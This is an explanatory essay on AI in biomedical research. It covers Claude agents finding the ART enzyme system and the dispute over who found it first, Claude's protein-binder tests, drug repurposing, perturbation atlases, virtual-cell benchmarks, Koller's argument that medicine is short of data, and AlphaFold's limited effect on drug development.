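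Recent work on other bacterial reverse transcriptases meets his standard. *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase*, a 2025 preprint, identifies a system called DRT10 that defends bacteria against viruses. The preprint also shows that the enzyme makes repetitive DNA and that an accompanying RNA determines the repeats.

IFLScience reports that another team took detailed images of a related system, DRT3, which contains two reverse transcriptases and an RNA. One enzyme copies the RNA in the usual way. The other uses part of its own structure as the template for new DNA, which surprised the researchers because reverse transcriptases normally need an RNA template. A list of the genes and their positions would not have revealed this. Nobody has yet done the equivalent work for ART.

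Harrington's criterion is a good measure of how much biologists have learned, and by that measure ART is a promising lead. The criterion is a less fair measure of the search. MIT Technology Review called the agents' work grunt work and denied that it was a discovery, but accepted that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth studying is proper science, and that it is notable for a general-purpose chatbot to do it.

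The scientists who praised the result made similar distinctions. Zhang read the preprint and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". He also considered it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery, according to *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report. Anthropic published his comments, so he was not a randomly chosen referee, though he knows the subject as well as anyone. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the change was real because an agent had taken a broad instruction and judged for itself what mattered in the data. He also said that most of the work lies in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

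Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota was less enthusiastic. Recul reports that he told CNN the results were preliminary and "don't demonstrate gene editing". None of the defenders had claimed that the results demonstrated gene editing.

### How much of the work was Claude's

The amount of human help matters because Amodei's ten-year forecast assumes an AI that can do a biologist's job, not just a good search tool. Anthropic's announcement credits its scientists with "only high-level direction" and limits their part to the first prompt and the laboratory work. According to the preprint, they did more. The agents ran the search alone, but in the analysis that followed, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely", which is closer to the preprint's account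 than the announcement is.

Human expertise also shaped the agents' task. Yoon and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases as their test case, and they explain in the preprint that in bacteria these enzymes often come with a partner protein and RNAs that do not code for proteins. This gave them reason to expect that the agents would find something interesting. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. He said such systems are "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

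Claude still did more than a conventional search program, which has to be given the pattern to look for. The agents found the repeats on a side path, so it seems that nobody told them to look there, and the agent that noticed the repeats also checked whether they were new. A graduate student who did the same would expect to be an author of the paper, and the student's supervisor would also get credit for choosing the problem.

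The word "autonomous" in the preprint's title is accurate for the 21.5 hours of searching but misleading for the project as a whole. People chose the enzyme family, reviewed the reports, directed the later analysis and did the experiments. The abstract ends with the more careful claim that language models can "initiate biological discoveries".

### Mestre's claim to have known first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team already knew about the system. His account appeared in a New York Times article, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He came across the enzymes, which his team calls "jumbotrons", in jumbo phages in 2022. The team has studied them since but has not published its findings.

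In an interview printed in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), Mestre said the two groups have the same genes in the same viruses, an overlap that goes beyond similar families of proteins.

The question of priority became a scandal because Mestre had shared the work with Claude. He used Claude heavily in his research, discussed unpublished results with it, and had connected it to some of his working files, including his Google Drive and his team's Slack messages. He told the Times he was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". Martínez Ron (2026) reports in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* that Mestre will give up Claude and that he recommends others look for alternatives.

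Mestre has not accused Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and he says he cannot prove that Claude used it. He told CNN he thought it more likely that the search relied on much earlier knowledge and human guidance. He told Sabah that even if Claude had reached the result independently, he would call it AI-assisted science, because experts had set a narrow problem and prepared the data.

Anthropic denied the suspicion in a statement quoted by Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden*. It said that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that Claude had not learned from users' conversations, and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to those conversations.

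### What the evidence shows about priority

Both sides could be telling the truth about who knew first, because Anthropic says that nobody had published a description and Mestre says that his was unpublished. Scientists generally give priority to whoever publishes first, which favours Anthropic, but a finding can be known before it is published. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems". Amodei has also acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system with some similarities.

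Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, but he told the Times that his team had known of the repeats for "more than one year". Anthropic credits Claude with noticing the repeats, so Mestre's lead on the disputed point may be much shorter than four years. Dated drafts of his dissertation could settle this, but outsiders have not yet been able to compare them with the preprint.

There is no direct evidence that Mestre's work reached Claude. The overlap is weak evidence, because both groups were looking at viral DNA and could have found the same genes independently. Shipman's remark counts against Anthropic's claim to novelty, but it also makes a leak a less likely explanation. If several laboratories had come across these systems without Mestre's notes, Claude could have done so too.

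Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence for Anthropic's position. The session records show the agent examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats. The researchers also traced this behaviour to particular signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This suggests that Claude can spot such a pattern without having read about it. The evidence does not rule out that something in Claude's training made it more likely to look in the right place or to single out these repeats.

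Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's denial for that. In 2025 the company changed its consumer terms so that it could train models on the conversations of users who leave a privacy setting on. The denial would be more convincing if Anthropic explained how it kept such conversations out of the training data for the model that ran this search, and if Mestre said whether the setting was on in his account.

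Mestre wants AI companies to obtain explicit consent, say clearly how long they keep data, separate what a model reads while helping a user from what it learns in training, and let researchers check which connected services an agent can open. MIT Technology Review noted that a mathematician had made a similar complaint that same month, accusing OpenAI's models of using his work without credit. Anthropic's customers in the drug industry may have the same worry.

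Anthropic edited its announcement on 7 and 28 October but kept the title, in which Claude "discovers" the system, and the opening claim that its scientists gave only high-level direction.

### Did Anthropic overstate the result?

Anthropic was open about the main scientific gap, and readers could learn of it without searching the preprint. In the one-line description of its announcement, Anthropic said the function of the enzyme system, ART, is still unknown. Amodei wrote that the system's use in biotechnology, "if any", was not yet clear.

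The company's framing overstated these facts. Amodei called the result a "Claude-led discovery" of a molecular machine that might prove to be a new way to edit genes, although nobody has shown that its enzyme does anything. The comparison with CRISPR then spread more widely than the caveats. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) mentioned the unknown function, but under a headline about the "revolutionary gene-editing tool". When a news report mentioned the finding next to Amodei's forecast of cures within 5 to 10 years, a reader could easily take the finding as evidence for the forecast.

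Anthropic would have avoided most of this dispute by announcing that Claude had found an unexplained repeat array next to a known viral enzyme. That would still have been impressive, and it would have been easier to defend against Mestre and Shipman because Anthropic would have made no claim about who else knew.

Some of the dispute arises because there is no agreed test for discovery, whereas a laboratory can check whether the protein binders Claude designs bind their targets, as 354 out of 1,320 did in Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Each party used the word "discovery" differently. Anthropic meant noticing something that was not in the literature, while Harrington meant explaining how it works. Mestre held that nobody can discover what another team already knows, and that an AI has not discovered anything by itself if experts told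 it where to look.

### How far CRISPR had to go

The history of CRISPR supports both Anthropic's use of the word "discovery" and Harrington's. Accounts of it usually begin in 1987, when Japanese researchers studying a gene in *E. coli* came across the repeats and reported that they did not know the repeats' function. But the Nobel Prize went to Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, for turning CRISPR into a tool.

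| Step | CRISPR | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody reports the repeats | 1987 | 2026 |
| Researchers find that they produce short RNAs | 2002 | 2026 |
| Researchers show what the system does | 2007 | Not yet |
| Researchers turn it into a gene-editing tool | 2012 | Not yet |
| Regulators approve a treatment | 2023 | Not yet |

ART is therefore about where CRISPR was in 2002. Five years later, researchers at a food company proved CRISPR's function by showing that bacteria became resistant to a phage after adding pieces of the phage's DNA to their CRISPR arrays. The first approved CRISPR treatment came 21 years after the 2002 result, and at the same pace, a treatment based on ART would arrive in 2047.

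ART could move faster than CRISPR did, because biologists now have better tools and know from CRISPR what an array of this kind might do. It is also much more likely than CRISPR was, in hindsight, to produce no treatment. GEN notes that researchers have identified many other antiviral systems in bacteria since CRISPR, and few have led to anything doctors use.

Even if ART turns out to be a gene editor, a company would need a treatment ready for preclinical work by about April 2027 to meet the deadline in Amodei's investor video at the average pace that Sertkaya and colleagues found. Scientists would have about five months to show that the enzyme is active, find out what it does, learn to direct it, and get it to work safely in human cells, and nobody involved has suggested that they can do this.

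ART could be useful sooner as a laboratory tool, which needs no clinical trial. Taq polymerase changed medicine that way. But even a laboratory tool needs a known function.

The CRISPR dates also bear on Amodei's argument that more intelligence would bring such discoveries much sooner. Yoon and colleagues describe reading DNA sequences as the bottleneck, and their agents clearly speed that up. But with CRISPR, the long delay came after somebody noticed the repeats. If Anthropic repeated its search every week with the same yield, it would have nearly a thousand reports a year, and each promising one would need experiments like those on DRT3. Amodei would answer that AI will plan those experiments too. In this case people still had to carry out the experiments, and they do not yet know what ART is for.

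## Whether medicine is short of intelligence or of data

Claude found ART by reading DNA sequences that others had already collected, but finding out what the system does requires new experiments. If most of the facts needed for cures are already in papers and databases, a model could find them by reasoning better than any scientist, and progress would depend mainly on computing power. If nobody has measured those facts, progress depends on how fast laboratories and clinics can measure them.

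Hardly anyone thinks medicine is short only of intelligence or only of data. Amodei lists missing data among the limits on AI, and expects AI to design new experiments as well as reason about old ones. Some people close to the AI companies stress how little biologists know. Vas Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's board, says they understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body, according to קאהאן (2026), in *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות*. The number is a figure of speech, like David Ricks's 10%. Mahajan and Trefethen, writing for the OpenAI Foundation, expect "many remaining breakthroughs" to come from combining new models with more observations of the world. In practice, people disagree about how much AI can learn from existing measurements and how many new ones it could make unnecessary.

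### Claude's protein binders

The best-documented evidence that medicine is short of intelligence is Anthropic's test of Claude at designing protein binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, asked how much of a specialist's work an AI agent could do. A specialist starts by choosing a patch on the target's surface. One program generates shapes that might fit the patch, a second finds a chain of amino acids that should fold into each shape, and a third predicts how the finished protein and the target would fit together. The third program also gives a confidence score, which the specialist uses to help decide which designs to discard, rework or send to a laboratory. This work usually takes days or weeks for one target.

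Anthropic gave two versions of Claude the names of the targets and a few basic facts about them. Claude also had publicly available design programs, a computing budget, and 16,000 words of instructions on how to run such a project. With no further scientific guidance, it delivered 30 designs per target in one or two days. Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they bound to their targets, without knowing how Claude had ranked them.

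The test covered 1,440 designs for 16 targets. One target clumped in the laboratory, so Shanehsazzadeh left out its 120 designs. Of the remaining 1,320, 354 bound, a hit rate of 27%, and Claude produced at least one binding design for 14 of the 15 remaining targets. Anthropic calculated a usual hit rate of 10 to 15% from a public database of designed proteins.

A general average is a rough benchmark, because some targets are far easier than others. Adaptyv had run open competitions on six of the same targets, which allows a closer comparison:

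| Target protein | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| GDF-8, inactive form | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Adaptyv concluded that Claude had beaten the hit rate in every competition. Shanehsazzadeh is more careful, and reports no clear difference for EGFR or 15-PGDH. The threefold advantage that Adaptyv highlights for 15-PGDH is based on one binder from Claude and one from the competition entrants. Claude's reading material also included the published results of four of these competitions, which the original entrants did not have.

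Half of Claude's binders were for three easy targets, and its hit rate on the other twelve was 17%. Specialised models can do much better on some targets. Biohub, a research organisation funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, reports hit rates of 36 to 88% for small binders that its scientists designed with their own model against five targets, including EGFR, where Claude's hit rate was 11%. The two groups may have counted binders differently, but current tools look capable of better results than Claude's.

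Even so, Claude did the work of a trained specialist on many targets at once, and some of its binders were very good. Its best design for RBX1 bound about ten times as tightly as the competition's winner when Adaptyv tested them side by side. Claude also produced 12 binders for TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira, for which several expert groups had reported no binders.

### What the binder result depends on

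Claude added mainly labour and know-how. The ability to tell good designs from bad came from the structure-prediction programs, which learned from decades of laboratory measurements of protein shapes. Claude ranked its own designs largely by those programs' scores, and its ranking did no better than the scores themselves. Biologists had also studied most of the targets for years. The result is therefore evidence that intelligence is scarce in a field where other people have already collected the data.

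Even there, the computer's scores barely predicted on which targets the designs would do poorly. None of Claude's 90 designs bound a bacterial protein called MBP, and only three of 90 bound BBF-14, a protein that does not exist in nature. On a scale from 0 to 1, designs for the three worst targets typically scored 0.68 to 0.70, compared with 0.72 for two of the successful targets. Shanehsazzadeh concludes that testing the designs remains the only way to learn which targets a project has succeeded on.

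The tests also checked only whether the designs bound to their targets, not whether they changed what the targets do. Binding alone may achieve nothing. Anthropic says that a good binder is just the first step, and that proteins of this kind are not a standard type of drug.

Drug development is not short of binders and similar molecules. David Shaywitz points out in Timmerman Report that public databases hold more than a million molecules known to act on some target, while only a few thousand drugs are on the market. More molecules would help most where researchers already know that acting on the target would treat the disease. TNFα is one such target, but five approved drugs already act on it.

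### New uses for old drugs

In another kind of test, researchers ask an AI for a treatment idea and then try it in a laboratory. In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose hypotheses, criticise one another's proposals and rank those that remain. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, asked it for drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that many liver diseases cause. It suggested three types of drug that affect which genes a cell uses. Peltz picked two other candidates himself from the scientific literature.

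His team tested all five drugs on small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue. Two of the AI's three suggestions reduced the scarring, but neither of Peltz's did. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, was already approved to treat cancer, so doctors know a good deal about its side effects.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from only five drugs. If two of the five work, a random split would put both in the AI's group of three 30% of the time. Google's researchers reported a second success in leukaemia, where a compound called KIRA6 killed cancer cells in a dish at a low concentration, but many compounds that do this fail in patients.

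These cases do suggest that the published literature holds useful ideas that nobody has put together. The information scientist Don Swanson found an example in 1986. One set of papers described how Raynaud's syndrome affects the blood, and another, which never mentioned the disease, showed that fish oil has the opposite effects. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial three years later found that it helped some patients. An AI model that can read everything should find many more such connections.

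A literature search can only connect published findings, and it cannot show how many cures remain to be found that way. Repurposing works best when the drug and its effects are already well known. For a disease whose cause is unknown, the finding that would link it to a treatment may not be in any paper.

### Two thousand agents and 74 mice

The largest recent example combines new measurements with AI analysis. In March 2026 the start-up PerturbAI released an atlas of what happens in the mouse brain when genes stop working. *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers disabled 1,947 genes linked to disease, different ones in different cells, and recorded which other genes became more or less active. They profiled 7.7 million cells from the brains of 74 mice, according to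 *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data* (Orelli, 2026).

This is perturbation data, which can show cause and effect. If a cell changes after researchers disable a gene, and similar cells with the gene intact do not, disabling the gene probably caused the change. But the 7.7 million cells amount to only about 4,000 per gene, spread over many types of brain cell.

In October OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research, a biomedical institute in California, used OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind to interpret the atlas. They ran 1,946 agents at the same time, in a run that took 32 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026). The agents analysed how cells had responded, searched the literature for possible explanations, and combined the results into chains of reasoning that linked a gene to a biological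 mechanism.

OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* presents these agents as a way to find clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's "in minutes instead of months". The "months" figure comes from PerturbAI's estimate that people working one step at a time would need several months to a year. 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026) points out that nobody timed a human team on the same task.

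In a blind comparison with reports from a single agent, biologists also preferred the larger system's explanations 75% of the time. This means they found the explanations more novel, better supported or more worth pursuing, but the explanations are still hypotheses, and experiments have to test whether each one is correct.

Both sides can cite this case as support. The agents had nothing to interpret until PerturbAI had disabled genes in living animals, which took months. But once the atlas existed, making sense of millions of cells would have been the slow part, and AI nearly removed that delay. The partners now plan to look for new drug targets together. If their targets are better than those biologists choose from the same atlas, that would be much stronger evidence than the 32 minutes that medicine is short of intelligence.

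### Predicting experiments nobody has run

A good enough virtual cell would settle much of the argument in the optimists' favour, because researchers could use it to predict a drug's effects instead of measuring them. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, calls this the "cell perturbation prediction problem" and considers solving it the key to finding targets faster.

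The best-known test of such models, published in *Nature Methods* in 2025, had disappointing results. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple formulas. Their main data came from an experiment in which other researchers had switched on 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in human leukaemia cells. The models learned from the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then had to predict how the other 62 pairs would change the cell.

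The simplest serious competitor just added up the two separate effects:

predicted change for A and B together = measured change for A + measured change for B

Suppose switching on gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units, and switching on gene B raises it by 1. The formula predicts that switching on both will raise it by 3. By design, it cannot predict interactions, where the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. All seven models still made larger errors than the formula. The researchers also tested predictions for single genes whose alteration was not in the training data, and no model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of the changes in the training data.

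In another test from the same paper, the kind of data mattered more than the sophistication of the model. Training on large collections of undisturbed cells helped very little. Training on perturbation data from a different type of cell helped more, even with a simple linear model.

Researchers at Shift Bioscience, which develops virtual cells, responded later in 2025 by arguing that the usual scoring methods were at fault. Most genes hardly change in any one experiment, so a model can score well by predicting little change. With better-calibrated measures, some deep-learning models did beat the simple ones. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, trained a newer virtual-cell model called State on data from more than 100 million perturbed cells and reported that it improved on earlier methods. If the improvement holds up, it is partly due to the data.

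Individual predictions have also come true. In October 2025 researchers at Google and Yale used a model trained on single-cell data to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, looking for one that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model predicted that silmitasertib would do this, and in laboratory cells the drug and the signal together increased the relevant marker by about 50%. One confirmed prediction shows that the method can work, but the share of its predictions that are confirmed would be more informative.

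### Koller's case for more measurement

Daphne Koller has made the fullest argument that medicine is short of data. She taught machine learning at Stanford for nearly 20 years and started the drug company insitro in 2018. Her August 2026 essay, *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands*, appeared on the website of a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in insitro.

Koller expects AI to transform medicine eventually. But she doubts the hope for rapid cures because, as she says in Timmerman Report, people don't know enough biology for a clever AI to find the answers in it. She divides drug discovery into finding the mechanism that drives a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and getting the drug to the right patients. AI has made most progress on the second task. She says drug makers have become good at making drugs that act on a chosen mechanism, but that they often choose the wrong one.

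Drug makers seem to be trying fewer new targets. Between the mid-2010s and 2024, active drug programmes nearly doubled, from about 11,000 to 21,000, while the number of new targets entering development each year fell from about 100 to 30, according to 新浪科技's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the essay. Fewer than 40 targets now account for about a quarter of the pipeline. Returning to known targets is partly sensible because they are safer investments, but more molecules for the same targets will not cure a disease that has no good target.

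Koller's argument about data is mostly about coverage. The largest collections describe hundreds of millions of cells, but most of those cells were undisturbed. Measurements of undisturbed cells show what a diseased cell looks like, but not what would happen if a drug blocked one of its proteins. Koller estimates that a fuller map of cause and effect would need about 1,000 times as much data as exists.

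The need for data grows so fast because the possible experiments multiply. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Disabling each one in a single type of cell takes 20,000 experiments, but disabling every possible pair would take about 200 million. Researchers would then have to repeat the work for other cell types, stages of disease, doses and lengths of time. Closing a thousandfold gap would take ten doublings of the stock of perturbation data. That would take the whole of Amodei's decade at one doubling a year, or five years at one every six months, in which case faster laboratories would matter at least as much as better models.

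Koller's figure is a rough estimate, and she doesn't think all of that data is necessary. She writes, "We don't need a universal causal model in order to make medicines". A model of one disease in the relevant cells might be enough. Intelligence could further reduce the amount of data needed if it is used to choose the most informative experiments. For instance, researchers don't have to measure the combined effect of two genes if their separate effects add up, and AI might learn to recognise the pairs whose effects don't.

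Doctors have also often used treatments without fully understanding how they work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but scientists didn't work out how it acts until the 1970s. The science blog Nintil argues that researchers are far from understanding all of biology "but that's okay". Semafor goes further, predicting that new treatments will come from pattern recognition in huge amounts of biological information, without human-like understanding. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks scientists must understand a disease before they can treat it. But Semafor is referring to patterns in new information, from instruments that can measure thousands of proteins at once, for example, so on its view AI may replace theory but people will still have to collect the data.

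新浪科技 reports Koller as attributing the failure of more than 90% of drugs in trials to a badly chosen mechanism. That version of her claim is too strong. Shaywitz notes that Koller's own review of the evidence includes other causes, such as too little of the drug reaching the right tissue or a poorly designed trial. Better molecules and better trials would help in those cases.

Koller has a commercial interest in her argument because her company, Insitro, is built on it. Insitro has raised about $800 million and collected more than 20 petabytes of data from automated cell experiments. Collecting the right data first may be the better strategy, but by August 2026, after eight years, the company's first drugs were only approaching human tests.

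### Why the missing data stay missing

Some valuable measurements have not been made because nobody has a good enough reason to pay for them. A company can patent a drug it invents, but if it finds a better way to predict whether drugs will work, its competitors also benefit and it may never recover the cost. Shaywitz credits this point to Jack Scannell, who is known for studying the falling productivity of drug research, and suggests that public funders and disease charities may have to pay instead.

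The OpenAI Foundation reasons the same way about its data grants. Mahajan and Trefethen look for data that are scarce, follow a process across several steps, or measure the thing of interest directly. Direct measurement matters for personal cancer vaccines, for example. Their designers now sequence a tumour's genes and use them to predict which targets will appear on its surface, because measuring the targets is difficult and expensive. A better model trained on the same sequences could repeat the same mistakes. One of the grants pays for measuring the surfaces directly.

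In other cases the data exist but AI has trouble getting them. Laura Luebbert and her colleagues asked AI agents to fetch sets of virus sequences from a large public database, using 120 realistic requests with known answers. The systems' average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. An older version of Claude, asked three times for the same 266 Ebola sequences, returned 106, then 15, then 5. An analysis based on one of these incomplete sets dated the origin of the 2014 Ebola outbreak to 1922.

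The team then gave the agents a simple program that queries the database in a fixed and reliable way. Every agent's accuracy rose above 90%, and the best reached 99.7%. A more intelligent model also did better without the program, so intelligence and good access to data can partly replace each other here. But the program cost far less than a new frontier model and made the cheap models nearly as reliable as the expensive ones.

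### Why mathematics is different

AI's progress in mathematics is the best reason to expect that intelligence alone can produce great discoveries. In 2026 AI systems began solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know, but they do not show that it can cure Alzheimer's in the same way.

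If each step of a mathematical proof follows from the ones before, the theorem is true, and a computer can confirm this without any data from the outside world. The argument that blocking a certain protein will slow Alzheimer's may be reasonable at every step, but the drug can still fail because of something that nobody had measured and that closer reading of the argument would not reveal, such as a second protein that takes over when the first stops working.

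Mahajan and Trefethen likewise write that AI has recently contributed new knowledge in fields where people can verify a breakthrough without collecting new data, such as parts of mathematics, but they expect medicine to need more observations. Anthropic also notes that most recent AI discoveries came in areas where people can check results quickly.

Being able to check answers quickly helps an AI find them as well as confirm them. A system working on a proof can try thousands of approaches and learn at once which steps fail, while a drug meant to slow dementia can take years to test. Koller points out that no amount of computing power will make the disease progress faster so that researchers can see sooner whether a drug worked.

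Some biological questions do resemble mathematics. One is whether a stretch of DNA contains a repeated pattern, which Claude's agents answered for ART from the sequence alone. Chemical analysis is similar. Anthropic gave Claude the raw files from a laboratory's tests of a compound, and within 25 minutes it calculated a purity of 96.4%, close to the laboratory's own figure of 96.33%. Intelligence was the scarce part of that job, since the instruments took the measurements in minutes but the laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement.

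Researchers can make more of biology resemble mathematics by inventing quick tests that reliably predict outcomes in patients. Amodei expects AI to help invent them. Researchers still have to validate each new test, because an AI relying on a fast test with poor predictive validity would only get better at the wrong thing. To establish that a blood marker predicts dementia, they have to measure the marker and then wait to see who develops dementia. Shaywitz, who once did this kind of work at Merck, recalls how much evidence a company wanted before it would cancel a drug because of such a marker. Regulators want even more before they will accept a marker in place of a patient's actual outcome.

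### How to settle the question

The fairest test is to have AI predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them. Researchers would choose the experiments, collect sealed predictions from AI models, human experts and a simple formula like the one that beat the virtual cells, then run the experiments and publish every score. Because the results would not exist yet, no model could have seen them in training. Protein scientists have run contests much like this for decades, and one of them showed how accurate AlphaFold was. OpenADMET's planned competitions will also be blinded.

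In 2025 the Arc Institute held a contest in which teams predicted how human stem cells would respond to the loss of certain genes, with the measured responses hidden from them. Some teams found they could raise their scores by rescaling their predictions in ways that had nothing to do with biology. A good contest should therefore also ask for something a drug maker would use, such as which ten of 100 genes are worth pursuing.

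To test intelligence and data separately, the organisers would have to vary one at a time. They could give an older and a newer model the same information, then give one of them new perturbation data. If the newer model forecasts much better from the original information, medicine was short of intelligence. If both forecast poorly without the new data, and adding it improves the forecasts, medicine was short of data. The answer may well differ between diseases, with intelligence helping more in those caused by a single gene.

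Forecasts about cells wouldn't show what happens in people, so the most valuable contest would be to predict the results of Phase 2 trials, which only about 28% of drugs pass. Suppose an AI ranked 100 drugs before their trial results came out, and 28 succeeded, including 21 from the top half of its ranking. The success rate would be 42% in the top half and 14% in the bottom half, a gap that would very rarely arise by chance. Forecasters could start with trials due to report soon and have a first answer within a year or two.

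Accuracy scores for trial forecasts need to be compared with a baseline. In 2023 Insilico Medicine reported that its forecasting system had been correct on about 79% of the Phase 2 results it predicted in advance. At the industry's usual success rate, predicting failure every time would be correct about 72% of the time.

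## What AlphaFold has and has not done for drug development

A blind contest in 2020 showed that AlphaFold could predict protein shapes far better than any earlier program. Google DeepMind began releasing its predictions for free the next year, so researchers have had five years to use them. That makes AlphaFold the best test so far of whether a breakthrough in AI for biology leads to new medicines.

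### The protein-folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids is cheap to find because it follows directly from the DNA. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Researchers have solved about 130,000 different structures since the 1970s, which leaves more than 99.9% of known proteins without an experimental structure, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026).

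The protein-folding problem is to predict a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids alone. Trying every possible shape would take too long. By a 1969 estimate, a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Checking them all at 10¹³ shapes a second would take 10³⁴ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10¹⁸ seconds.

AlphaFold 2, the version that won in 2020, gets around this by comparing the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one during evolution often goes with a change in the other, so the comparison gives clues about which parts of the chain lie close together. The model learned from solved structures how to turn these clues into a shape. It works nearly as well when nobody has solved the structure of a similar protein.

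The contest, called CASP, has run every two years since 1994. Teams predict structures that other scientists have measured but not yet published. The main score is an average of four percentages:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the team placed within 1 ångström of their measured positions, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, about the width of a hydrogen atom. The judges regard a prediction that scores 90 as equal in accuracy to an experimental result. Up to 2016, winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged 88 on 96 targets in 2020, with a typical backbone error of about 1.5 ångströms, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*.

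In July 2021 DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 and 365,000 predicted structures, including almost all human proteins. Until then, only 35% of human proteins had any experimental structure, often of just a fragment, according to DeepMind's *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. DeepMind added 560,000 structures that December and raised the total to more than 200 million in July 2022. Every structure comes with scores for the model's confidence in each part. AlphaFold 2 won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

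Andrei Lupas, one of the CASP judges, said of AlphaFold 2, "This will change medicine". The trade publication BioCentury predicted in *What DeepMind's leap means for structure-based drug developers* (2021) that the main benefit would be letting drug makers work on more targets, more quickly. From the start, others expected less. Mullard, in *What does AlphaFold mean for drug discovery?*, called the implications "more incremental. For now." The chemist Derek Lowe wrote in Chemistry World's *Why AlphaFold won't revolutionise drug discovery* that the achievement was impressive but that harder problems remained.

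### What a predicted shape leaves out

A protein's structure can be very useful to drug makers. In the 1980s researchers found that HIV could not infect cells if mutations had disabled one of its enzymes, the protease. Others solved the enzyme's structure in 1989 and found a well-defined pocket in it. Chemists then designed molecules to fit the pocket, and the first such drug, saquinavir, won approval in 1995. A good prediction of the structure might have saved some time before 1989, but it would not have shown that the protease was worth blocking, which researchers knew from experiments on the virus.

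AlphaFold 2 also usually predicts a protein in a single default shape, but real proteins change shape. Some have pockets that open only when a drug binds. Experimenters can see these pockets by solving the structure with the drug attached.

Small errors in a predicted structure can matter too. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experiments, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. A chemist can ignore such an error on the far side of the protein, but not in the pocket where the drug would bind. Henderson likewise finds in *AlphaFold in drug discovery* that whether a prediction is good enough for a chemist depends on the target and the question.

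The protein's shape also doesn't show how tightly a drug will bind, which depends on small differences in energy. At body temperature, a molecule binds ten times as tightly if binding releases about 1.4 more kilocalories per mole, and a single extra hydrogen bond can supply that much. Two molecules can sit in a pocket in almost the same way and still differ tenfold in how tightly they bind.

The biggest omission is whether acting on the protein would help a patient, which is where many drugs fail however well they bind.

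### AlphaFold 3 and the systems that followed

Later systems deal mainly with binding. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how a protein and another molecule, such as a possible drug, fit together. Boltz-2, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released free of charge in 2025, also predicts how tightly they bind. Chemists had usually relied on slow physics simulations to estimate binding strength.

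Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, wrote in February 2026 that understanding structures alone "was not sufficient" for discovering drugs by computer. It also acknowledged that AlphaFold 3 could do badly on molecules unlike those in its training data, which is where many of the best opportunities for new drugs lie.

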